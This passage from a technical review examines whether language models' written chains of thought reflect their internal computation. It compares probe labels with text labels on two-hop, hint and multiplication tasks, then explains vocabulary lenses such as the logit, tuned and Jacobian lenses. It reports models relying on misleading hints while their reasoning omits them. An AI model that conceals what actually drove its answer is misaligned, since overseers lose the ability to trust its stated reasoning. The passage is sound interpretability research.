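$$F_1^{+} = \frac{21.6}{21.6 + 31.6} \approx 0.41, \qquad F_1^{-} = \frac{115.2}{115.2 + 31.6} \approx 0.78$$

The average macro F1 is 0.595. The two labels agree in 68.4% of responses, but mostly because neither shows reliance on the hint. Macro F1 weights both classes equally, so a model can't score high just because it rarely relies on the hint.

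Swapping $b$ and $c$ doesn't change the score, so a model that conceals its reliance on hints can get the same score as one that claims a reliance it doesn't have, although the first is much more worrying. Unrelated labels also don't score zero. Llama's probe label is yes in 37.8% of responses and its text label in 15.4%. If the labels were independent, both would be yes in about 5.8% of responses, and the score would be 0.47.

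### Where the probes sit and where their labels come from

The first task uses two-hop questions, such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. They come from TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues built from Wikidata in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). The strategy is to reach the answer, Pattie Mallette, through the linking entity (called the bridge entity in many papers), Justin Bieber, instead of recalling it directly. The prompt tells the model to name a linking entity before it answers.

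Hong and colleagues trained the probe on the corresponding one-hop questions, such as who Hailey Bieber's spouse is, without written reasoning. The probe reads the last token of the subject, "Hailey Bieber", and predicts the first token of the correct answer, so its labels come from the dataset rather than from the model's behaviour. On the two-hop question, they applied the probe to the subject's last token both in the question and where the model repeats the subject in its first step, and counted a detection at either position.

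The text label depends on an exact match with the linking entity's name. If the chain names a different entity, the probe tests for that entity instead. If the probe detects it, the response counts as agreement, because the chain is wrong but faithful. Otherwise, the response goes in the text-only group.

The second task adds a hint to exam questions from MMLU, such as a user's remark that they think the answer is D. The hinted option is always wrong. To label the training data, Hong and colleagues compared the probability of the hinted option with and without the hint, and counted an increase of more than 0.1 as influence. Elsewhere they describe the label as whether the answer switched to the hinted option.

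They also describe the probe's position inconsistently. The main text puts it at the last token of the hint, before the model has written anything, while the appendices put it at the answer letter. The second position is probably correct, because they excluded responses without an answer letter. The hidden state at the answer letter can reflect the whole chain of reasoning as well as the chosen answer.

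An important baseline for the probe is a simple rule that only checks whether the answer matches the hint, which might do nearly as well. Since the hints are wrong, choosing the hinted option is already good evidence of influence. Llama chose it in 40.4% of responses, and the probe found influence in 37.8%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.8% and 13.8%.

For the text label, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint. It was instructed to count any sign of awareness, even if the smaller model rejected the hint.

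The third task is two-digit multiplication. The prompt requires long multiplication, so the model writes two partial products and then their sum. The strategy is to get the answer by adding the partial products instead of recalling it. The text label is yes if the written partial products add up to the written sum.

Hong and colleagues created the internal labels by corrupting the chain. A correct chain for 62 × 79 contains the partial products 558 and 4,340, which add up to 4,898. They changed each partial product in turn by up to 9 in either direction, leaving the other as it was, and had the model write the sum again. If 558 becomes 561, a model that adds the written numbers should get 4,901. They labelled the model as following the procedure if its new sum was exactly the total of the written numbers in at least one of the two runs. They trained the probe to predict this label from the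 hidden state just before the sum.

Every other outcome counted as direct recall, even when the model made an addition error or corrected the false product 9 × 62 = 561. The same ambiguity affected the corruption tests by Jia and Mu.

The published multiplication scores were probably computed without the probe. An appendix describes the protocol as a causal metric that needs no probe, and it reports that Qwen3-8B followed a corrupted number 66.3% of the time, which equals the share of internal "yes" labels in the main results. If the probe wasn't used, its errors can't distort the scores, but the scores also don't compare the text with anything read from the model's hidden states.

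Jia and Mu trained similar probes on a wider range of questions. The probes used Gemma-2-9B's hidden states from before, at and after an altered step to predict whether the error would carry through or the model would bypass the step. On balanced data, they beat the majority-class baseline by 13 to 29 percentage points. Hidden states from after the alteration may reflect the model's reaction to an error rather than its reliance on an ordinary step, but leaving out positions changed the results by at most 1.8 points.

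### Scores for three models

Hong and colleagues tested three fairly small open-weight models. The last column below is calculated from their percentages and shows the score that unrelated labels with the same frequencies would get.

| Task and model | Both | Probe only | Text only | Neither | Score | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% | 0.467 | 0.49 |
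| Two-hop, Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% | 0.511 | 0.40 |
| Two-hop, Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% | 0.448 | 0.35 |
| Hints, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 27.0% | 4.6% | 57.6% | 0.595 | 0.47 |
| Hints, Qwen3-8B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 77.2% | 0.586 | 0.50 |
| Hints, Gemma 2 9B | 9.0% | 29.9% | 2.0% | 59.1% | 0.574 | 0.45 |
| Multiplication, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 26.2% | 7.9% | 53.7% | 0.587 | 0.48 |
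| Multiplication, Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 10.2% | 0.590 | 0.48 |
| Multiplication, Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 23.8% | 0.759 | 0.49 |

The scores range from 0.448 to 0.759. Most are only about 0.1 above the level for unrelated labels, and Llama's two-hop score is slightly below that level. Gemma on multiplication is the only clear exception.

On two-hop questions, the most common mismatch for every model is that the chain states a linking entity the probe doesn't find. On questions with hints, the usual mismatch for Llama and Gemma is that the model relies on a hint its chain doesn't mention. When the probe found that a hint had influenced the answer, Llama's chain acknowledged the hint 28.6% of the time and Gemma's 23.1%. Qwen3-8B relied on hints less often, and its mismatches split almost evenly.

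On multiplication, Qwen and Gemma mostly wrote sums that added up but didn't follow the corrupted numbers. The larger Qwen3-14B did this more often. It was more accurate than Qwen3-8B (80.5% against 76.3%), but it followed a corrupted partial product in only 45.6% of cases, and its score fell to 0.524. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models rely less on their written steps, although Hong and colleagues rightly decline to infer a trend from one extra model.

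Llama's usual mismatch on multiplication is the reverse. The model followed the procedure but wrote the wrong sum. The paper illustrates this type of mismatch with a chain in which Qwen3-8B wrote 558 and 4,340 correctly, then gave their sum as 4,858. Calling this type of mismatch unfaithful is questionable. A reader can see exactly what the model did and where it went wrong, so a chain like this may be entirely faithful.

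*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "observable" faithfulness, whether the text is valid and consistent with its answer, from causal faithfulness, whether the text reflects the computation. The text label for multiplication checks part of observable faithfulness. Comparing the text label with a causal label partly measures how well the model adds.

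### The developer of *Plane Crazy*

For one two-hop question, Llama had to name the stock exchange that lists the developer of the game *Plane Crazy*. It wrote that PopCap Games developed the game and trades on NASDAQ, and so answered NASDAQ. In the dataset, the developer is InnerWorkings, which the probe ranked above PopCap. Hong and colleagues classify this as a probe-only mismatch, in which the model represented the right company but wrote a different one.

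The case is only weak evidence that the model failed to report something it knew. The probe predicts only the first token of a name, and it reads the hidden state before the model has written any developer, when several candidates may still be available. The final answer doesn't show which company the model used, because the dataset's question and Llama's mistaken chain both end at NASDAQ. After further training that rewarded agreement with the probe, Llama named InnerWorkings and still answered NASDAQ. It may have used either company or guessed a well-known exchange.

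The probe may also have memorised the link between "Plane Crazy" and the first token of "InnerWorkings", if its training data included the one-hop question about this game's developer. Splitting the data so that no subject has questions in both the training and test sets would rule this out.

The example is also hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. The rule puts a chain in the text-only group if it names a wrong entity that the probe doesn't find, unless finding the right entity takes priority. Probe-only mismatches make up 17.5% of Llama's responses but almost none of Qwen's or Gemma's, so the rule may not have worked the same way for every model. An appendix gives the share of responses where the probe finds the linking entity as 11–21%, but Llama's share in the main results is 29.7%.

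### How far to trust the probes

On new data, the probes reproduced their labels with an accuracy between 0.83 and 0.91. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. On the hint task, for example, always answering "no" for Qwen3-8B would match about 86% of the probe's own labels. The F1 score for the "yes" class is more informative, and it ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

Errors at this level lower the score, but not enough to explain the results. Suppose a model relied on hints as often as Llama seems to, its text always matched that reliance, and the probe was right 90% of the time for both classes. The model would score about 0.90, far above Llama's 0.595.

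Hong and colleagues also asked whether the multiplication probe detects the procedure or only whether the answer will be right. They compared two groups of problems for which these explanations make opposite predictions. In the first, the model followed its written partial products and got the wrong answer because one of them was wrong. In the second, it ignored them and got the right answer. A probe for correctness should give the second group higher scores, but the first group scored higher on average:

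| Model | Followed the steps, wrong answer | Recalled the answer, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.595 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.340 |

A probe that detected hard problems, where the model is likely to be wrong, would also pass this test, but its accuracy would be too low. Qwen3-8B followed the procedure on 66.3% of problems and got 76.3% right, so a probe that treated every wrong answer as a sign of the procedure could match the labels at most 57% of the time. Together, the two results are good evidence that Qwen's probe detects something about the procedure.

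The evidence for Gemma is weaker. The average score for recalled, correct answers is right at the probe's cutoff of 0.5, so the probe must have misclassified many of these answers unless a few extreme scores distort the average.

### Hints in thinking mode

The main experiments used short chains. Hong and colleagues repeated the hint task with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where it writes a long trace before its final response, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

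The original Qwen probe was less accurate on thinking-mode outputs. Its macro F1 against the correct labels was 0.920 on ordinary outputs but 0.775 on thinking-mode outputs. A new probe, trained on thinking-mode outputs and using layer 22 instead of layer 16, reached 0.894. Without that retraining, some of the apparent change in Qwen's faithfulness would have come from the original probe's lower accuracy.

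The judge assessed the whole output first, and then only the text after the trace:

| Model and text judged | Both | Probe only | Text only | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 3.7% | 10.1% | 9.0% | 77.2% | 0.586 |
| Qwen3-8B, whole output | 7.0% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 0.352 |
| Qwen3-8B, final response only | 2.3% | 5.1% | 17.9% | 74.6% | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek distilled, whole output | 8.9% | 5.3% | 23.7% | 62.1% | 0.595 |
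| DeepSeek distilled, final response only | 3.1% | 11.1% | 2.2% | 83.7% | 0.623 |

When a hint influenced Qwen's answer, the whole output acknowledged it more than 90% of the time with thinking, compared with about 27% without. Thinking still lowered the faithfulness score for the whole output from 0.586 to 0.352, because the trace also discussed many hints that had no detectable influence. The probe detected reliance in only about a tenth of the responses that mentioned the hint.

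Many of those mentions may be honest. In one question, five lemons cost $2.00, and the hint gives $0.10 as the price of one. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, calculated $0.40 and explained that the suggested answer was wrong. The judge counted this as acknowledging the hint. If the probe correctly finds no reliance on the hint, the response is classed as a text-only mismatch, even though the chain accurately describes the model considering and rejecting the hint. Hong and colleagues note this limitation of the judge. Labeling whether the chain describes *relying* on the hint would avoid the problem.

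The distilled model shows the opposite problem. Its score is higher for the final response than for the whole output, although the final response acknowledges far fewer of the hints that mattered (about 22% against 63%). The whole output is clearly more useful for detecting hidden influences. About half of this model's outputs never reached an answer letter, so these figures cover just over half of the 600 test questions.

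Qwen's trace disclosed far more than its final response did. Young cites an earlier study that similarly found thinking traces may be more faithful than visible outputs.

### Is an undetected linking entity evidence of a shortcut?

In all three models, the most common two-hop mismatch is a chain whose linking entity the probe didn't find. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model reaches its answer through a shortcut, without recalling the entity internally. This would be a familiar kind of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model recalls "Pattie Mallette" directly and writes "Justin Bieber" because the prompt requires a linking entity.

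Researchers can guard against shortcuts more directly by removing questions that allow them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut as getting the right answer from only part of the question. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because it associates her with that country, or because that is a common answer. The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and questions that a model could answer without the subject. On the remaining questions, the best models connected two facts without writing the entity that links them in about 80% of cases when that entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

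Failing to detect an entity is much weaker evidence, because a tool can easily miss an entity that the model did recall. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or the first relation. For Llama 3 8B, that was about 13% of 82,020 questions. They then took questions where the model got both the full question and the first hop right, and looked for the linking entity at the last token of the subject. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe it. Even after trying every combination of layers, they found the entity in only 46% of cases.

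When they did find the entity, it first appeared at layer 9 on average. For the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Hong and colleagues searched only the middle third of the layers and chose layer 16. The entity may persist to layer 16, but searching only one layer and two positions will probably miss some cases.

A model that writes out its steps also has less need to recall the entity early, because it can do so when it writes the name. Hong and colleagues cite Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues as having observed such shortcuts. Yang's group also read a single position, and warned that their results might be a lower bound because recall is probably spread over layers and tokens. Their evidence for the first hop was fairly strong. When they changed a question to point to a particular entity, the model's internal recall of that entity rose in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

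A model can't write a name without representing it, but the name may be readable only just before the model writes it. The probe that Han and colleagues used for imminent mentions scored only 0.204 at random other positions in the same chains, which is below its null. If a chain contains "Justin Bieber", the model represented him at some point, even if a probe fails to find him at two earlier tokens.

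The text-only group is also mixed, since the scoring rule includes chains that name a wrong entity. Many of its chains also end in a wrong answer, because the models answered only 20–33% of the two-hop questions correctly. Even if every correct answer belonged to this group, more than a third of the group would be wrong for each model. In those chains the model may have guessed badly, but it can't have recalled the right answer directly.

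Detecting an intermediate answer doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In the paper's example of agreement, the question is which country contains the city where Shareef O'Neal was born. Llama wrote "Los Angeles" and then "the United States", and the probe found Los Angeles. But "the United States" is an easy guess for that question, so the model could represent the city without using it to reach the answer.

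An intervention by Hong and colleagues provides more direct evidence against the shortcut explanation. They replaced the linking entity's hidden state with that of an entity from another question, using questions whose labels moved towards agreement after later training. For Qwen3-8B, most of these questions came from the text-only group. Before that training, the swap changed an average of 61.2% of outputs across the three models. Some of these changes may reflect general disruption, which swapping in an unrelated state could measure. But if the models had ignored the linking entity, the swap should have had little effect.

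A simpler test would edit the text, replacing "Justin Bieber" with another man's name in the first step. The model would then continue from the edited step, and the test would check whether its answer changes to that man's mother or stays "Pattie Mallette".

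## Decoding hidden states with the model's own vocabulary

Hong and colleagues had to train a probe on questions whose answers they knew before they could look for "Justin Bieber" in a hidden state. A vocabulary lens doesn't need labeled questions, because it scores tokens with the model's own output matrix. A researcher can look through the top-ranked words for a particular reasoning step, or notice a step that nobody thought to train a probe for.

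### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens ("logits" are the raw scores that go into the softmax). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. The decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction from one layer to the next. The method has four steps:

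1. Take the hidden state $h_\ell$ at one token from a middle layer.
2. Apply the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer.
3. Multiply by the output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token.
4. Apply the softmax and read off the top tokens.

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose a model has just read "Three packs at £3 each cost, in pounds," and that its whole vocabulary is "three", "nine" and "pens". Hidden states have two entries, and the rows of $W_U$ for the three tokens are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The rescaling divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A middle-layer state of (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13), and the lens gives:

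| Token | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| nine | 2.26 | 0.62 |
| three | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| pens | −0.85 | 0.03 |

Apart from the rescaling, each score is a weighted sum of the state's entries, so the lens works like a set of linear probes whose weights come from the model.

The table shows what the model would output if it stopped at this layer. The later layers normally add to the state, and using the logit lens is equivalent to setting those additions to zero.

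### Why early layers come out garbled

That shortcut fails when the later additions are large. Belrose and colleagues point out that these additions may be far from zero even on average, in which case the model can come to rely on them as a constant correction. If the state at an earlier layer of the toy model is (9, 4) and the later layers always add (−6, 0), the model still ends at (3, 4) and outputs "nine", but the logit lens at the earlier layer gives "three" a probability of 0.79.

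Layers can also store the same information in different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared the statistics of hidden states across layers and found that they differ more the further apart the layers are. A few entries with extreme values widen these differences. In one 12-billion-parameter model, two such entries appear at the fourth layer and dominate the comparison from there on.

The logit lens does badly on several model families. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token is often just the input token in more than half of the layers. This failure is easy to miss, because a word from the question can look like a concept the model is using.

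The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens ($q_\ell$) and once for the model's real output ($p$), and compared the two averages:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the difference between the outputs of two models, one 75 times the size of the other, is 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rise in the ranking from one layer to the next partly because the lens favours it more at the second layer. Checking the same token on unrelated prompts would detect this effect.

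Some of the trouble comes from the choice of matrix. GPT-2 and Gemma use one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while Llama and Mistral models have a separate matrix for each job. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, report that in models of the second kind, early layers tend to be much more readable through the input matrix. Their visualisation tool blends the two according to depth:

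$$W^{(\ell)} = \Big(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\Big) W_{\text{in}} + \frac{\ell}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

At layer 8 of 32, the input matrix makes up three quarters of this decoder, so it will tend to return words from the prompt. Whether that is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens by learning a small translation for each layer:

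$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ accounts for the average of what the later layers add, and the square matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the toy model, $b = (-6, 0)$ turns (9, 4) back into (3, 4), and the lens outputs "nine". If a layer stored its two entries in the opposite order, $A$ could swap them back.

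Training needs no human labels. The model itself stays fixed, and an optimiser adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens as close as possible to the model's own final distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Belrose and colleagues argue that this target doesn't reward the lens for learning information the model lacks, which a probe trained on correct answers can do. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so a lens may not need retraining every time a developer updates a model.

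The tuned lens has a drawback for studying written reasoning: it is trained to match the model's final distribution, which covers only the next token. When a model is about to start its chain of thought, the next token is something like "First", so a perfect tuned lens would output "First" even if the model had already settled on £9. The target matches the answer only just before the model writes it, and at that point the lens can't distinguish an answer the model has settled on from one it is only about to mention.

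Training can also hide intermediate results. In the toy model, the correction removed a surplus of "three" from the hidden state. Removing it was right if the surplus was a constant offset. But it could have been the number of packs, which the model used at that layer and removed later. The training objective rewards removing it in either case, because it measures only the match with the final output.

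### Linking entities in two-hop questions

Researchers used the logit lens early on to look for steps that a model takes without writing them down. In their first study of two-hop questions, Yang and colleagues applied it at the end of the phrase that describes the linking entity, such as "the spouse of Hailey Bieber". Their recall score for an entity $e$ is the log of a logit-lens probability:

$$\text{EntRec}_\ell(e) = \log P_\ell(\text{first token of } e)$$

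Yang and colleagues' evidence for the first hop rests on this score. It uses only the first token of a name because the lens scores single tokens, and most names are longer. A high score for "Justin" therefore fits Justin Timberlake as well as Justin Bieber. They ran a control experiment and concluded that the score is a reasonable proxy, but it can't show which Justin a model recalled in any one case. Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it can output more than one token.

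Silent two-hop reasoning was also rare in the models of that time. In the later study, which removed questions with shortcuts, Yang and colleagues measured how well 41 models connected two facts without writing the link between them. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored just 8.4% and 7.6% overall, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer commonly shows up in earlier layers than the linking entity. At the last token of the question, entities from later hops are often easier to decode than those from earlier hops, even in shallow layers. The paper compares this early signal to an intuition about the answer and finds that it can influence the final prediction, more so in weaker models and on questions with more hops. So a lens that shows "Pattie Mallette" in an earlier layer than "Justin Bieber" doesn't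 prove that the model skipped Justin Bieber, because an associated name can appear in early layers while the model also works through the link.

### Looking for silent steps in a looped model

Huginn-3.5B is a looped transformer that runs the same four blocks repeatedly before it produces each token. In principle it could use the loops to reason step by step without writing anything. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such steps in small arithmetic problems like "(9 + 8) * 2", with the model running 16 loops and instructed to give only the answer. The paper compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which passes the hidden state through the model's last two blocks before decoding it.

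The two lenses gave opposite results, and which one produced digits depended on the block. After the fourth block of the loop, the logit lens produced words like "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens produced digits from the same hidden state. After the first block, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words like "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens on one block could have reported either that the state was full of numbers or that it contained none.

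Lu and colleagues therefore used the best block for each lens and traced the tokens for the intermediate and final results through the loops (6 and 7 for 2 * 3 + 1). If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should have climbed the ranking first. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, both tokens climbed quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the order reversed in most examples. This could mean that the model rechecks its result, a possibility they left for future work. They found little evidence of silent step-by-step reasoning, but they stress that their tools may be too weak to rule it out.

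Two features of the test weaken the null result. First, the blocks were chosen partly for how well their decoded tokens matched the final prediction, which could favour the final result over the intermediate one, although the other blocks showed no sign of steps either. Second, the baseline was the rank of the word "the". The chosen blocks decode mostly to digits on arithmetic questions, so any digit would probably outrank "the". A digit that plays no part in the sum would have been a better baseline.

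Huginn's accuracy also suggests that its loops do little reasoning. On GSM8K, going from 4 loops to 32 raised accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further loops didn't help. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring. Huginn is a small research model, so these results are weak evidence about looped transformers in general.

### Two continuations in one input

In soft thinking, the software doesn't choose a single token at each reasoning step. It averages the input vectors of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and feeds the average back into the model. Supporters hoped this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* by using the logit lens on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

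They found points where the two likeliest next tokens led to different continuations, and mixed the two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They ran the model once on the mixture and once on each token alone, then counted how many of the top five tokens from each single-token run appeared in the mixture's top ten. The top ten has room for both sets of five, so a high overlap with one continuation doesn't rule out a high overlap with the other.

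Over the first two or three layers, the overlap with both single-token runs rose. After that, the overlap with the first token's run climbed to 100%, while the overlap with the second token's run fell but didn't reach zero, because the two runs share some tokens. The next-token prediction from the whole mixture was also usually almost identical to the prediction from the first token alone.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model prunes the second path over successive layers. In the last layers, however, the logit lens is close to the model's actual output, so the overlap there mostly repeats the comparison of outputs. A second path could also persist below the top ten, or in a form that doesn't affect the next word. The first token also had both the larger weight and the better fit with the context, and swapping the weights would have shown which of these mattered.

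### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set out to find content that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, whether or not it is about to. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a causal question: if a hidden state changes slightly, how does the model's final state change, at that token and at every later one? The answer for one prompt is a matrix of sensitivities called a Jacobian. They averaged these matrices over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

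$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Averaging across prompts matters because a result from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to output a word with how the model uses that word in that prompt.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The two can differ for the toy state (9, 4), even when we consider only the effect on the same token. If moving the first entry by 1 moves the final first entry by only 0.2 on average, and the second entry passes through unchanged, then $J_\ell h_\ell = (1.8, 4)$ and the J-lens gives "nine" a probability of 0.78. But if the later layers just subtract a constant 6, as before, the sensitivities are all 1, so $J_\ell$ is the identity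 and the J-lens gives the same wrong result as the logit lens. The J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates but has no equivalent of the tuned lens's $b_\ell$.

One average per layer may also be too coarse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages each cluster separately.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the predicted output. In one question about colour, the intermediate concept is Mars and the answer is "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced fragments such as "vah" in the lower ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward,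 with "Mars" only further down its list.

Across the six sets, the J-lens found the intermediate concept most reliably and the tuned lens least. The J-lens did only modestly better than the logit lens on two-hop questions, and Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful. The tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, and the logit lens did better than the J-lens through most of the network. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which lens will reveal a reasoning step.

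They also found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the first third of the layers comes from its bias vector $b_\ell$. The matrix $A_\ell$ is almost the identity there, and without $b_\ell$ the output is nearly the same as the logit lens's. This vector is the same for every prompt, so the improvement comes from general token frequencies.

### Unspoken steps in Claude models

For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". Each token has its own J-lens vector. They put the vectors for the two words into a matrix $V$, measured how much of each the hidden state contains, and swapped the two amounts:

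$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the rest of the hidden state stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-hop prompts, a swap of this kind put the matching new answer first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the linking concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the swap worked only because the "ant" vector contains some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

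Longer calculations can leave a sequence of intermediate results across the layers. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The J-lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only at the end. Lu and colleagues looked for this order in Huginn. The two models differ greatly in size and the lenses also differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

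These experiments mostly concern answers given without written reasoning, but one bears directly on what a chain of thought is for. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If they are right, the written steps were part of the calculation, not just a report of one the model had already finished.

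The evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers, who mainly studied models whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. But they released their code and a version for open models, and a Hugging Face post, *J-Space*, works through a small example on one of the open models.

### Words without a token, and words too easily found

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts whose names are single tokens. In a test scenario involving blackmail, it returned "black" and "ext", which a reader has to recognise as pieces of a longer idea. For photosynthesis, its closest match was "phot". On 126 two-hop prompts, it identified linking concepts well when their names were single tokens, but got sharply worse as the names grew longer.

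A variant called the template lens avoids this. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word $w$ without using it, averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, and compared that average, $\mu_w$, with the average $\mu$ for all words:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the entries vary together, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With about 12,700 words, the template lens decoded "blackmail" in full and did about equally well on short and long words. Swapping its vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. However, someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes gives the answer already in early layers,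 as the tuned lens does.

The choice of layer matters for every version. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed the next token in the last few. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this restricted range among the method's main limitations. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect it.

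A long enough list of words will usually contain something that looks relevant. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as found if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They usually examined 25 layers, so with $k = 10$ a concept has up to 250 places to appear. Because the vocabulary is large, a random word will still rarely appear, but words related to the prompt are more likely to. After the model had read only "shark", the J-lens listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Finding "spider" after a question about webs is therefore weak evidence of a reasoning step unless a swap or a comparison with similar prompts that don't need the spider supports it.

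Words from the prompt have the same effect. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to think of a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept usually appeared in the J-lens. Mentioning the concept without telling the model to think of it worked almost as well. So in a hint test, the hinted answer could appear in the lens simply because it is in the prompt.

A word can also appear in the J-lens without playing a part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, including one in Spanish, and the name of the language appeared at similar rates whatever they asked the model to do. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

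When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But the J-lens showed no numbers during this task. Numbers appeared only when answering a question required stating the length or using it in a further step.

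## When a probe and a vocabulary lens give independent evidence

A probe trained on line lengths might have found what the J-lens missed when the model broke its lines at a fixed width. Researchers therefore often apply both kinds of tool to the same hidden states. When the two agree, the second result is weaker confirmation of the first if both tools make mistakes for the same reasons.

Suppose that 20% of hidden states contain a certain linking entity. A probe detects it in 90% of those states and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. After a positive result, the probability that the entity is there is

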